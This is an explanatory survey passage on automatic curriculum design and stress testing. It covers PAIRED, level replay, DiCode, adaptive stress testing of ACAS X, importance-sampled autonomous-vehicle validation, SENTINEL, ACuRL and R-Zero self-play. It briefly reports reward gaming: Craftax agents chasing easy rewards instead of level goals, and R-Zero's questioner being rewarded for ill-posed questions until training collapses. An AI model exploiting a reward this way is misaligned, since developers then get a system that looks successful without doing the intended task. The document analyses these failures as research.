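The repair that Dennis and colleagues propose is called PAIRED, short for Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design. It adds another agent, the antagonist, which attempts the same levels as the agent in training, the protagonist. The adversary's reward is the difference between their scores:

regret = antagonist's score − protagonist's score

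Calculating the true regret requires the best possible score, which is unknown for a newly generated maze, so the method uses the antagonist's score instead. The antagonist receives the same reward as the adversary, which trains it to do well in mazes where the protagonist does badly.

The table compares the two ways of rewarding the adversary on three mazes.

| Maze | Protagonist's score | Antagonist's score | Adversary's reward for failure alone | Adversary's reward in PAIRED |
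|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.90 | 0.95 | −0.90 | 0.05 |
| Hard but solvable | 0.20 | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An adversary rewarded only when an agent fails will choose impossible mazes. PAIRED instead rewards the adversary for how much better a second agent, the antagonist, scores than the agent being tested. An impossible maze earns no reward because neither agent can solve it, so the adversary does best by choosing hard mazes that only the antagonist can solve.

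Once the protagonist scores 0.7 on the hard maze, the gap is only 0.1 and the adversary has to look for another maze. The adversary also has a reason to raise the difficulty gradually, because agents score more for reaching the goal quickly. If the protagonist fails on both a short maze and a long one, and the antagonist scores 0.9 on the short one and 0.6 on the long one, the adversary gets a higher reward for the short one. The levels therefore get harder as the protagonist improves, without anyone setting a schedule.

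Dennis and colleagues proved that if all three programs reach an equilibrium, with the adversary and antagonist doing as well as they jointly can, the protagonist has the policy with the smallest worst-case regret. If success and failure are clearly distinct and some policy succeeds wherever success is possible, the protagonist's policy will too. But training doesn't always reach an equilibrium, and the antagonist only approximates the best possible policy. If a maze has a solution that the antagonist hasn't learned to find, the gap is zero, just as it is for an impossible maze, so the adversary can't use the gap to distinguish them.

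The team tested the trained agents on human-designed mazes that none of them had seen. On one called Labyrinth, PAIRED agents reached the goal in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for agents trained against an adversary rewarded when they failed and 0% for agents trained on random obstacles. On another, called Maze, PAIRED agents succeeded in 18% of trials and the other agents never did. All three groups did well on simple levels with scattered blocks, so PAIRED's large advantage was limited to the harder mazes.

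### Keeping the levels that worked

Unlike PAIRED, which has to train three programs together, Prioritised Level Replay (Minqi Jiang and colleagues, 2021) trains only the agent. It generates levels at random, runs the agent on them, scores each by how much the agent might still learn from it, and stores the highest-scoring ones. It then alternates between generating new levels and replaying stored ones.

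Scores go out of date as the agent learns, so the method also favours levels it has not used for a while. Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026), in *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, give the rule for choosing a stored level:

P(level) = (1 − τ) × (its share by rank) + τ × (its share by time since last use)

The number τ sets the balance between a level's rank and the time since the agent last trained on it. Suppose the store holds three levels, each weighted by one divided by its rank, so the weights are 1, 1/2 and 1/3. Their shares by rank are 55%, 27% and 18%. If the agent last trained on these levels one, two and seven rounds ago, their shares by time are 10%, 20% and 70%. With τ at 0.3, the overall chances are 41%, 25% and 34%, so the level with the lowest score is more likely to be chosen than the one ranked above it.

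A later method, ACCEL, makes small random changes to levels that have scored well, which tends to produce new levels near the limit of the agent's ability.

### Do the scores measure regret?

The method depends on a regret score, but there is no antagonist to provide one. Developers have instead estimated regret in two ways, both based on the agent's own prediction of how well it will do. One subtracts the agent's current prediction from the highest score it has achieved on the level. The other averages how far events turned out better than the agent predicted, ignoring the moments when they turned out worse.

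Both go wrong if the agent predicts badly. An agent that always solves a maze, but sees so little of it that it expects to succeed only 60% of the time, will give the maze an estimated regret of 0.4, although the true regret is zero.

In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tested how much this matters in practice, using a simulated robot that had to drive to a goal with distance readings from a laser scanner. They collected 2,500 mazes, spread evenly from those the robot never solved to those it always solved, and compared the estimates with its success rates. The estimate based on the highest past score rose slightly with the success rate, so it tended to favour mazes the robot had already mastered. The other estimate was a little better at picking out half-learned mazes, but it was so noisy that it also picked out mastered ones. A robot training on these scores would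 spend much of its practice on mazes it had already mastered.

Rutherford and colleagues replaced both estimates with learnability, p(1−p), where p is the agent's success rate on the level. The formula comes from earlier work by Georgios Tzannetos and colleagues. One justification is that p is the chance of a success to learn from and 1−p is the room for improvement, so their product is roughly the expected improvement. The product is also the variance of a result that is either success or failure, so it measures how inconsistent the agent is.

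| Success rate p | Failure rate 1−p | Learnability p(1−p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

A generator that ranks levels by failure rate puts the impossible ones at the top, as the adversary did. Learnability is zero for any level the agent always fails, whether the level is impossible or only too hard for now.

The generator makes about 5,000 random levels, runs the agent on all of them and keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability. The agent then trains for about 50 rounds on a mixture of these levels and new random ones before the generator repeats the process. The extra test runs add computing time, but only a little if the simulator is fast.

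To compare methods, Rutherford and colleagues generated 10,000 random solvable mazes, found the ones where each agent did worst, and ran the agent on those again. Without the second run, some mazes would count against an agent only because it was unlucky the first time. Averaged over all the mazes, a single robot did about equally well whichever method had trained it. On its worst mazes, the robot trained using learnability did clearly better than those trained using the usual estimates of regret.

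The problem was the estimates of regret, not regret itself. When Rutherford and colleagues restricted training to solvable mazes, so that the failure rate was close to the true regret, choosing mazes by failure rate worked as well as choosing them by learnability, but it performed poorly once they lifted the restriction. Outside an experiment, information about which generated levels are solvable is seldom available.

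Learnability requires a clear success or failure, and the success rate p is hard to measure near zero. If the agent solves a level once in a hundred attempts, ten attempts will show no success about 90% of the time, and the generator will discard the level as impossible. Learnability can also overrate a level. A level that depends on a coin toss scores 0.25, the maximum, however long the agent practises, just as a screen of static keeps attracting an agent rewarded for surprise. Mitsides and colleagues suggest adding a measure of learning progress to catch such cases.

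The generator also still has to come up with a useful level by chance. If the designers know which task the agent must eventually master, the generator can instead work towards it in steps. But in a navigation task, a position halfway between an easy goal and a hard one may be inside a wall. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning with Measurable Task Representation Learning* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns which tasks are alike from what happens when the agent attempts them. Two goals on opposite sides of a wall can then count as far apart, even if they are close in a straight line. In navigation tests, agents trained this way learned faster than those whose generator used ordinary distances.

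### Language models that write or choose the levels

In 2026, Mitsides and colleagues had language models write levels as computer programs for Craftax, a survival game in which the agent gathers materials, makes tools and armour, and fights its way down through a series of floors. A useful level might start the agent beside a workbench with iron already in its pack, so that it can learn to make armour without first having to find everything it needs.

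Their system, DiCode, creates a new level in four steps.

1. It picks a "parent" level that the agent solves at least half the time, and whose existing offspring, if any, are all still too hard. Among these it favours the ones with high learnability.
2. A language model reads a description of the parent and the agent's success rates, and describes a new level in words.
3. The model turns the description into code, which can alter the map, the starting equipment and some of the rules, such as how much damage a blow does.
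4. A short trial run removes code that doesn't work.

In one case, the agent had become good at making iron armour when given workstations and materials. The model then wrote a version of the task that didn't provide them and had a longer list of goals.

DiCode also gives the agent a bonus for reaching a level's goal, worth at least twice the agent's recent average score in the real game. Without the bonus, the agent tends to ignore the goal and collect the easy rewards that Craftax gives for actions like eating. Its success rate then looks low, and the language model wrongly treats the level as too hard.

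After two billion steps of training, DiCode's agents scored an average of 48.55 in new Craftax worlds, about 17% more than the 41.59 scored by the best of the other methods. DiCode's agents made iron armour in 47% of games, compared with 15%, and reached the gnomes' mines in 32%, compared with 9%. They also beat two kinds of gnome that no other agent beat, one in 15% of games and the other in 11%.

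The 41.59 came from ordinary training with no choice of levels. Level replay and learnability did no better here, but they could choose only among maps, whereas DiCode could also change equipment and rules. Mitsides and colleagues removed parts of DiCode to see which ones mattered.

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full system | 48.55 |
| Parent level chosen at random | 46.44 |
| Smaller language model (80 billion parameters instead of 235) | 45.88 |
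| Smallest language model (30 billion) | 44.38 |
| Model sets the goal but cannot change the world | 42.82 |
| Ordinary training | 41.59 |
| Model gets no information about the agent | 41.12 |

A language model that writes levels without knowing how the agent is doing adds nothing to ordinary training. Choosing at random which earlier level to build each new one from lowers average performance only slightly, but agents trained this way beat the two kinds of gnome in fewer than 1% of games. Winning hard fights depended on choosing the right earlier level.

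A language model can also choose from levels people have already made. In *Open-Ended Multi-Agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-Modal LLMs* (Pantè, Fanti and Capobianco, 2026), agents fight as a team in the strategy game StarCraft. After each round of training, a language model that can interpret video gets a recording of a battle and the win rate, then recommends the next task.

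The team had never won one of the tasks, so its learnability score would have been zero. But the video showed the team gaining a clear advantage in numbers, then losing to a single remaining enemy. Based on the video, the model recommended continuing with the task, and the win rate rose to about 80%. Pantè and colleagues chose this case as an illustration, but they also found that the method trained better agents than either numerical scores or the same model without the video.

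### Finding the likeliest failure

A system that is close to deployment needs a different kind of test, one that shows its developers how it could still fail. There is almost always some way. For example, an oncoming driver can swerve into an automated car's lane too late for any automated car to avoid the crash. Developers learn more from failures that are likely to happen.

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, designed a search for them. A program controls everything in a simulation that would otherwise be random, such as the wind or what other drivers do. It looks for the sequence of disturbances x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on that ends in a failure and has the highest likelihood:

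maximise p(x₀) × p(x₁) × p(x₂) × …, given that the last state is a failure

Each probability also depends on the situation at the time. The program earns a large reward if the run ends in a failure. Otherwise, it receives a penalty equal to how far the system was from failing, so near misses are penalized less and guide the search toward failures. At every step the program also receives the logarithm of the disturbance's likelihood, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the likelihoods.

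Suppose one violent swerve, with a probability of one in a million, would cause a crash, and so would three ordinary turns in a row, each with a probability of one in 20. The swerve adds −13.8 to the program's reward, while the three turns add −9.0 in total because their combined probability is one in 8,000. The program therefore reports the three turns, which a developer might not have thought to check.

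Lee and colleagues used this on prototypes of ACAS X, a system the US Federal Aviation Administration was then developing to warn pilots of a possible collision and tell them to climb or descend. A failure was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The team could not see the software's inner workings. They could control only the seeds for the simulator's random number generator, but that was enough because the same seeds always reproduced the same encounter. The search chose seeds with an upper confidence rule like the one for choosing between two ways of braking.

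The search started from 100 different two-aircraft encounters and found a near-collision in 18. In one of them, ACAS X instructed a pilot to climb. The two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before the pilot responded, so the climb took the pilot's aircraft towards the other one. ACAS X reversed the instruction, but the pilot needed time to respond to that too. In a comparison with equal computing time, random simulation found no near-collisions.

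With three aircraft, the search found 25 in 100 encounters. In some of these, all three aircraft received the same instruction to climb, so they kept converging without gaining vertical separation. The developers knew of this fault and were working on it.

No warning system could have prevented some of the failures, in which an aircraft suddenly climbed or dived at another just as they were about to pass. To focus on avoidable failures, Lee and colleagues ran a second simulation alongside the first, with the older warning system, TCAS, in place of ACAS X. The search earned a reward when ACAS X failed and a penalty when TCAS failed. This resembles PAIRED, with TCAS as the antagonist. The search produced 27,000 paths from 2,700 starting encounters, and 28 of the paths ended in a near-collision with ACAS X but not with TCAS. When the roles were reversed, 39 paths ended in a near-collision with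 TCAS but not with ACAS X.

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to cars. It searched for failures using deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network by trial and error. Compared with the earlier search, this one found failures that were more likely to occur and used less computation.

### Why a count of failures is not a failure rate

The search found a near-collision in 18% of two-aircraft encounters. Simulations by MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, cited by Lee and colleagues, put the true rate for a later version of ACAS X about a thousand times lower, at 1.7 in 10,000 across almost six million random encounters. The 18% is the share of encounters in which a deliberate search for failures could find one, and a longer search would probably raise it without any change in the aircraft.

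The counts of 28 and 39 have the same limitation. They suggest that ACAS X is the safer system, but only the random simulations measure how much safer. On the same six million encounters, the rate with TCAS was 2.2 in 10,000.

A tester can create danger on purpose and still recover the true crash rate if it tracks how much more often the danger occurs in its tests than in the world. Suppose that on one road another car cuts in dangerously on one trip in 100,000, and an automated taxi crashes in a tenth of these cases. The true rate of these crashes is one per million trips. The tester makes a car cut in on half of its simulated trips, so 1,000 trips produce about 500 cut-ins and 50 crashes, a raw rate of 5%. Cut-ins are 50,000 times as frequent in the simulation as on the road, so the tester divides 5% by 50,000 and gets one crash per million trips.

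Each cut-in was 50,000 times as common in the test as on the road, so each crash should count as 1/50,000 of a crash. Fifty of them add up to 0.001 of a crash in 1,000 trips, which is one per million. Random simulation would have needed about 50 million trips to produce 50 crashes. Statisticians call this importance sampling, and the general formula is

crash rate ≈ (1/n) Σ crashᵢ × P(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

where n is the number of tests, crashᵢ is 1 if test i ended in a crash and 0 if it didn't, P(xᵢ) is the probability of that sequence of events in real traffic, and q(xᵢ) is its probability in the test.

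The correction works only if the tester gives some chance to every sequence that could lead to a crash in real driving. Suppose the taxi also hits stopped lorries, on five trips in a million, and the tester never includes a stopped lorry. The estimate will still be one per million when the true rate is six, because reweighting can't account for failures that never appeared in the test.

### Training traffic to test a car

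Some automated cars are so safe that measuring their crash rate in ordinary traffic would take hundreds of millions of miles. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues used importance sampling to reduce that distance. They simulated traffic that behaved like recorded human drivers, then trained a neural network to decide when, and with what probability, the most dangerously placed vehicle near the car under test should make an aggressive move. All other vehicles drove normally. The chosen vehicle always had some chance of driving normally too, so any sequence that could occur in the original simulated traffic could still occur in the test.

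The network was hard to train because few moments in traffic come close to a crash. Feng and colleagues therefore kept only those moments, discarding over 99% of the data, and joined them together. On a simpler version of the task, where the network only had to cause crashes, it learned well from this reduced data but made no progress when trained on the full data.

In the basic experiment, a car drove 400 metres along a two-lane highway. It crashed in 0.32% of tests in the trained traffic, about 20,000 times as often as in normal traffic. After reweighting, the crash rate estimated from the trained traffic agreed with the one estimated from normal traffic. The table shows how many tests it took to estimate the crash rate to within about 30%.

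| Test | Normal traffic | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated car, 400 m of highway | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated car, 25 km of highway | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Simulated car at a roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Real car on a highway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Real car on an urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

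The real car was a Lincoln running Autoware, an open-source driving system. It drove on a track while its software received simulated vehicles as if they were real, so hitting one did no damage.

A badly trained tester can cause many crashes and still give false reassurance. When Feng and colleagues trained the network on data gathered with its own latest policy, it caused more and more crashes, but the reweighted estimate came out too low. They corrected this by gathering the data with a fixed policy.

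The estimate also applies only to the simulated conditions. Feng and colleagues varied the traffic and the shape of the road but not the weather, so a car could do well on every test and still be unable to stop on ice.

### Tests of whole driving systems in 2025 and 2026

*Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (Zhou, 2025) tested Baidu's Apollo driving system on variations of situations from a Chinese database of real crashes. Its search found 84% of the safety-critical scenarios, more than random testing or two other search methods. This figure measures how thoroughly the search covered the dangerous cases and doesn't measure how often Apollo would crash.

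Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, argue that testers should not focus only on rare cases. They cite a finding that over 90% of automated vehicles' crashes happen without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. They propose combining the method of the 2023 study, which several of them worked on, with something like a driving test, in which an independent tester checks specific skills.

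The driving test needs cases that are hard but possible, so Liu and colleagues use human drivers to set the limit. In the cut-in test, for example, they calculated how hard the automated car would have to brake to avoid a collision, then compared this with how hard human drivers braked in 11,701 recorded cut-ins. A case is high-risk if it requires harder braking than 99% of those drivers used. If it requires harder braking than any of them used, the testers treat it as infeasible and leave it out.

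Such a limit depends on the road. A cut-in that requires braking at 4 m/s² is manageable on dry asphalt with a friction coefficient of 0.8, where a car can brake at almost 8 m/s². On snow with a coefficient of 0.2, no car can brake harder than about 2 m/s², so the same case is impossible. The tests were designed for daytime driving in sunny or cloudy weather, at up to 30 mph.

*Part II* (2026) tested the latest version of Autoware on 14 skills in simulation, and Autoware passed six. A single collision was enough to fail a skill. The results varied widely (see table).

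| Situation | Share of test runs ending in a collision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Another car cuts in | 0% | Pass |
| Left turn across oncoming traffic | 2.6% | Fail |
| Right turn | 32% | Fail |
| Oncoming car drifts into the lane | 71% | Fail |
| Pedestrian crosses away from a crossing | 79% | Fail |

The testers deliberately included many high-risk cases, so these percentages aren't crash rates either. Autoware was also very cautious in most of the skills it passed. It overreacted to about four in five of the cut-ins.

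To estimate the crash rate, the team put Autoware into simulated traffic with occasional aggressive moves and reweighted the results. They first checked that simulated human drivers crashed about as often as real ones in Michigan, at 2.93 crashes per million miles compared with 3.00. Autoware's estimated rate was 3,010 per million miles, about a thousand times the human rate. Liu and colleagues note that Autoware may not match commercial systems such as Waymo's, so the result is weak evidence about robotaxis already on the road.

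A system this unsafe hardly needs accelerated testing, since 17,000 miles of ordinary simulated driving would produce about 50 crashes. A car as safe as a human driver would have to drive 17 million miles to produce as many crashes, and testers would have to repeat the test for every new version of its software.

The tests also showed that Autoware stopped unexpectedly at certain roundabouts, a fault nobody had been looking for. The team reported it to the developers, who fixed it.

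## Can language-model agents write their own training problems?

In DiCode, a language model wrote game levels for a different kind of agent. The agent in training can also be a language model, such as one that serves bank customers or edits spreadsheets. These agents often train by trial and error on a fixed set of tasks, and they soon master some while making no progress on others. Researchers have therefore started using language models to write new tasks during training, based on what the agent currently gets wrong.

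### Why some tasks teach an agent nothing

A common training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the agent make several complete attempts, called rollouts, at the same task. It compares each rollout's reward with the group's average. If two of eight rollouts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. Training then makes the agent more likely to act as it did in the successes and less likely to act as it did in the failures. If all eight rollouts succeed, or all eight fail, every reward equals the average and the agent learns nothing from them.

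For an agent with success rate p, the chance that eight rollouts include at least one success and one failure is 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸.

| Success rate | Chance of a mixed group |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8% |
| 0.1 | 57% |
| 0.5 | 99% |
| 0.9 | 57% |
| 0.95 | 34% |

Like the learnability score p(1−p), this favours tasks the agent solves about half the time, but tasks with quite different success rates also do well. At a success rate of 25% or 75%, about nine groups in ten are still mixed.

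Developers can discard the uniform groups and try other tasks, a technique called dynamic sampling. But the agent has already spent time on the discarded rollouts, and the technique can only choose among existing tasks. In one airline booking test, the agent passed every attempt in 45% of the groups in ordinary training and failed every attempt in another 12%, so more than half the groups had no contrast between success and failure.

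### How SENTINEL responds to success and failure

That test comes from *SENTINEL* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a problem generator for customer-service agents. The main experiments use a simulated bank. The agent talks to a customer, searches 698 documents for the bank's rules, and uses software tools to look up and change records. A language model, Kimi-K3, plays the customer. At the end, a program compares the bank's database with the correct result.

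When all eight rollouts of a task succeed, SENTINEL writes a harder task that depends on the same rule. In one case, the agent had learned to work out a savings rate from several bonuses. In the harder version, the customer's balance is below $10,000, the minimum for the better base rate, for half the month, but the customer demands that rate for the whole month.

A task counts as never solved after two full groups without a success. Kimi-K3 then reads a failed attempt and looks for the step where the agent went wrong, and SENTINEL builds an easier task around that step. In one task, for example, a customer wanted a debit card unlocked after entering the wrong PIN. The agent had to refuse, close the card and order a new one, but it wrongly told the customer that fast delivery and a premium card design were free. The easier task asks only for a replacement card. Once the agent masters that,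 it gets harder versions that are closer to the original.

Most of the new tasks come from tasks that the agent solves only sometimes. Kimi-K3 groups the failures by shared mistake, and SENTINEL invents new customers who might tempt the agent into the same mistake. It found 47 kinds of mistake at the bank. In one, a customer miscalculates their cash back and complains of being underpaid, and the agent gives in and files a dispute that the records don't support.

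All of this follows up past mistakes or successes. SENTINEL also searches for bank rules that no training task has used and writes tasks to test them. Wang and colleagues allowed at most one such task every three rounds. By training step 45, the agent had trained on six of these tasks, and four had produced at least one mixed group.

### From one missed fee to a new task

In one of the original tasks, a customer with three current accounts asks the agent to check November's cash machine fees. The accounts contain nine errors, and the agent should refund $9.50, $9.00 and $1.50. The agent succeeded in one of its first eight attempts. The diagnosis was that it found most but not all of the errors. In one failed attempt, it missed a $400 foreign withdrawal that was charged a $15 fee instead of the correct 3%, or $12.

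SENTINEL built a new task around this weakness. In the task, another customer with three accounts points out an obvious mistake, a $3 fee charged twice, and asks the agent to check the rest. An agent that tends to stop early will correct the duplicate and miss the other errors, such as a $20 fee on a $600 foreign withdrawal that should have been $18.

The agent passed this task in five to seven of every eight attempts until mastering it at step 44. On the original task, its next two groups had five and four successes. Then the agent made a different mistake, miscounting the free withdrawals on one account, and SENTINEL wrote three more tasks to address it. At step 42 the agent was back to two successes in eight.

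The example illustrates how the method works, but it is weaker evidence that the method is effective, because an agent whose success rate stayed at three in eight would still get one or fewer successes in about 14% of groups of eight attempts, and five or more about as often.

### Checking a task before the agent sees it

A task with the wrong answer would train the agent to break the bank's rules. SENTINEL therefore builds each task in four steps:

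1. Kimi-K3 searches the bank's documents for the rules that decide the situation and quotes them. A program confirms that each quotation appears word for word.
2. Kimi-K3 invents the customer and their records, writes instructions for how the customer should behave, and lists the actions a correct agent would take.
3. A program runs those actions on a fresh copy of the database. If a call fails, or needs an account number that the agent has no way to find, Kimi-K3 gets the error and tries to repair the task.
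4. In a separate review, Kimi-K3 checks the task against the full documents. It rejects the task if the rules allow more than one correct outcome or if the customer's story contradicts the records.

By step 45, SENTINEL had made 114 attempts to build a task and accepted 97 of the results.

| Reason for the new task | Attempts | Accepted | Used in training | Gave a mixed group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
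| A mistake on a partly solved task | 54 | 50 | 36 | 28 |
| The agent mastered a task | 35 | 26 | 22 | 11 |
| The agent never solved a task | 18 | 15 | 14 | 8 |
| No task had used a rule | 7 | 6 | 6 | 4 |

SENTINEL divides its effort among these four sources by how often their recent tasks have produced mixed groups. A task that produces one is a hit. A task that the agent passes every time, or that goes two groups without a mixture, is a miss. Each source's rate is

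(hits + 2) / (hits + misses + 4)

over its last 30 results. The added numbers start every source at one half, so a single early miss doesn't rule it out. SENTINEL allocates 90% of the probability in proportion to these rates and shares the other 10% equally, because a source that is unproductive now may become useful later.

Late in the bank experiment, partly solved tasks had 27 hits in 30, a rate of 85%. The sources for harder and easier tasks might both have had rates of 50%, and the limit on unused rules might have excluded the fourth source that round. In that case, a new task would have a 45% chance of coming from a partly solved task and a 28% chance of coming from each of the other two sources.

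### How much did the new tasks add?

The success rate of the larger bank agent, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, rose from 25.0% to 60.8%. Most of that gain came from supervised training on successful conversations by Kimi-K3, which raised the rate to 48.3% before SENTINEL's training began. From there, ordinary reinforcement learning on the original tasks reached 55.8% and SENTINEL reached 60.8%, so choosing new tasks to suit the agent accounts for the last five points.

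| Stage | Bank, larger agent | Bank, smaller agent | Shop | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 25.0% | 9.2% | 73.3% | 56.2% |
| After supervised training | 48.3% | 39.2% | 75.8% | 68.8% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 55.8% | 45.0% | 85.0% | 76.2% |
| SENTINEL | 60.8% | 47.5% | 88.3% | 81.2% |

The tests were small. The bank had 40 test tasks, and the agent tried each three times, so the five-point gain is six more successes in 120 trials (73 against 67). Two equally good agents could easily differ by that much by luck. Wang and colleagues also reported results from each method's best checkpoint, the saved version of the agent with the highest test score, so both methods look better than they would on new tasks.

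The four settings together give stronger evidence than any one alone. SENTINEL did better in all four, with 301 successes in 440 trials in total, compared with 284. It also did better in all four when Wang and colleagues averaged the scores of neighbouring checkpoints, so its lead doesn't depend on a single checkpoint that scored well by chance.

They then trained the larger bank agent with parts of the system removed or replaced.

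| Training | Success rate | Successes in 120 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Full SENTINEL | 60.8% | 73 |
| New tasks only from partly solved ones | 60.0% | 72 |
| 486 tasks written without reference to the agent, replacing the originals | 58.3% | 70 |
| 100 such tasks | 57.5% | 69 |
| Reused tasks from an earlier SENTINEL run | 56.7% | 68 |
| Tasks written once, from the starting agent's results | 56.7% | 68 |
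| New tasks without a diagnosis | 55.8% | 67 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 55.8% | 67 |

The whole gain disappeared when Kimi-K3 had no diagnosis of the agent's mistake, even though it could still write a harder or easier task in the same situation. DiCode had a similar result when its language model had no information about the agent.

Differences of one or two successes mean little here, but the training records contain many more attempts and show the same pattern. After step 15, about half the groups on the undiagnosed tasks were mixed, compared with 57–69% on SENTINEL's. Tasks written once at the start became less useful as training went on. The agent mastered the easy ones, and by the last third of training it failed every attempt in 49% of the groups on the rest, compared with 23% on SENTINEL's tasks.

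The trained agent also beat Kimi-K3, which scored 53.3% on the same bank tests. A model can write a task that it might fail as the agent because, when writing, it starts from the relevant rules and can run the solution to correct its mistakes. The agent has to find those rules during a conversation, sometimes while the customer argues.

### Exploring software before writing tasks for it

SENTINEL had the bank's written rules, but an agent that operates ordinary software by clicking and typing may have nothing similar. A language model writing tasks for an unfamiliar program may write ones that require functions the program doesn't have. *Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents* (Xue, Liao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with a system called ACuRL.

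ACuRL first lets the agent explore the program without a task, trying its menus and functions. The agent then looks through documents, slides or emails collected from the web, with instructions not to change them. GPT-5 uses recordings of both to write tasks. In one task, the agent has to rename slide 5, and in a later one it has to draw a line from the top of a pyramid to a particular piece of text.

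After each round of training, ACuRL measures the agent's success rate on the current tasks. If the rate is above 70%, GPT-5 adds steps or skills. If the rate is below 30%, GPT-5 splits the tasks into simpler parts. Otherwise, GPT-5 writes tasks that need the same skills in a different setting.

People checked 144 of the tasks and found eight invalid, mostly because the instructions were ambiguous, incomplete, or impossible to carry out in the program.

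Judging success is harder here than at the bank because there is no list of correct actions to replay. ACuRL's critic compares the program's state before and after the attempt, and must cite a screenshot or action as evidence for each requirement. It agreed with human judges on 93.7% of 288 attempts. When it recorded a success, it was right 94.5% of the time, so about one reward in 18 went to a failed attempt.

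Three rounds of training raised success in the chosen program by 3 to 29 percentage points, across six programs and two agents. The largest gain, from 51% to 80%, was in an email program with only 15 test tasks. The evidence is better for the slide program Impress, which had 107 test tasks. One agent's success rate in Impress rose from 31.1% to 40.7% with fresh tasks fitted to its results. The rate reached 36.4% with fresh tasks that ignored its results, but only 32.6% when the agent kept training on the first round's tasks. Fresh tasks therefore explain a little over half the gain, and fitting them to the agent explains the rest.

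In both SENTINEL and ACuRL, a separate model wrote the tasks. Xue and colleagues also tried having Qwen3-VL-8B, the model they were training, write the tasks instead of GPT-5. After one round, its score on Impress rose from 27.0% to 29.5%, compared with 30.8% when GPT-5 wrote the tasks. Their other agent, UI-TARS, followed written instructions too poorly to write valid tasks.

### Models that set and solve their own problems

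In self-play, a model learns both to propose tasks and to solve them. *Absolute Zero* (2025) applies this to programming, where one model does both and is trained to propose tasks it can learn from. The model might write a short program, choose an input and try to predict the output. A computer then runs the program to get the correct answer, so the answer doesn't depend on the model's prediction. *MM-Zero* (2026) extends self-play to pictures by adding a third role, in which a model writes code to draw the image that a question needs.

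Most questions can't be checked by running a program. R-Zero, a 2025 self-play method for mathematics, relies instead on agreement among a model's own answers. It starts with two copies of a model, a questioner and a solver. The solver attempts each question several times, and its most common answer becomes the answer key. The questioner gets its highest reward when half of the solver's answers match the most common one, because the question then appears moderately hard. The questioner loses reward for repeating itself.

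The weakness is that a bad question can also produce disagreement. Suppose the questioner asks how long a tank takes to fill at three litres a minute but doesn't give the tank's size, so the solver has to guess. If half of its attempts assume 90 litres and the rest assume other sizes, the question gets a perfect score for difficulty, and "30 minutes" is treated as the correct answer.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Questioning the Questions* that this happened often. They used a stronger model, GPT-5.6-Sol, to check samples of R-Zero's questions. The share that were valid fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. R-Zero then kept the questions with a middling level of agreement, and 27.6% of those were valid. The filter was meant to pick useful questions, but it passed invalid ones at about 1.7 times the rate of valid ones.

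To test whether the bad questions did any harm, Li and colleagues trained one copy of a model on 1,273 questions, of which 507 (40%) were invalid, and another on the same set after GPT-5.6-Sol had repaired the invalid ones. Training on the original set raised the average score on seven mathematics tests only from 46.2 to 46.5, while training on the repaired set raised it to 49.9.

R-Zero's questions also became less varied. The five most common types made up 17% of its training set in the first round and 69% in the fifth. Its penalty for repetition didn't prevent this because it compared wording, and so treated the most common type as 22 different groups. *R-Diverse* (2026) calls this a "diversity illusion" and also attributes it to R-Zero comparing questions only within the current batch, which lets the questioner return to old types in later rounds without a penalty.

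Over ten rounds, R-Zero's average score rose from 46.2 to 49.1 and then fell to 34.6. By then, the solver's most common answer was correct for 2% of the valid questions.

### Keeping self-play from collapsing

Li and colleagues built a modified system, R-Quest, in which the solver also checks whether questions are valid. Before self-play begins, R-Quest uses examples labelled by GPT-5.6-Sol to train the solver to reject questions with missing or contradictory information. During self-play, the solver checks each new question nine times, and the questioner loses reward if most verdicts are "invalid".

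R-Quest also uses a frozen copy of the original model to compare each question with eight others from the batch. If any of the eight requires essentially the same calculation, the question earns no reward. A question whose type makes up 10% of the batch has about a 43% chance of passing this check (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43), but the chance falls to about 6% if the type makes up 30%.

| After ten rounds | R-Zero | R-Quest |
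|---|---|---|
| Solver's most common answer is correct (valid questions only) | 2% | 55% |
| Average mathematics score (46.2 before training) | 34.6 | 51.9 |

At least 94.5% of R-Quest's questions were valid from the fourth round on. Its scores eventually collapsed without the validity check and declined more gently without the repetition check. Making the repetition check stricter, with 16 comparisons instead of eight, increased variety but lowered the scores, possibly because it rejected harder versions of familiar problems that the solver still needed to practise.

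The solver also began to reject too many valid questions. On a set of 297 questions, the tenth-round solver identified 86% of the invalid ones, but its balanced accuracy of 73% implies that it accepted only about 60% of the valid ones. A system that can generate thousands of questions can lose some valid ones without much harm, as long as they aren't mostly the hardest.

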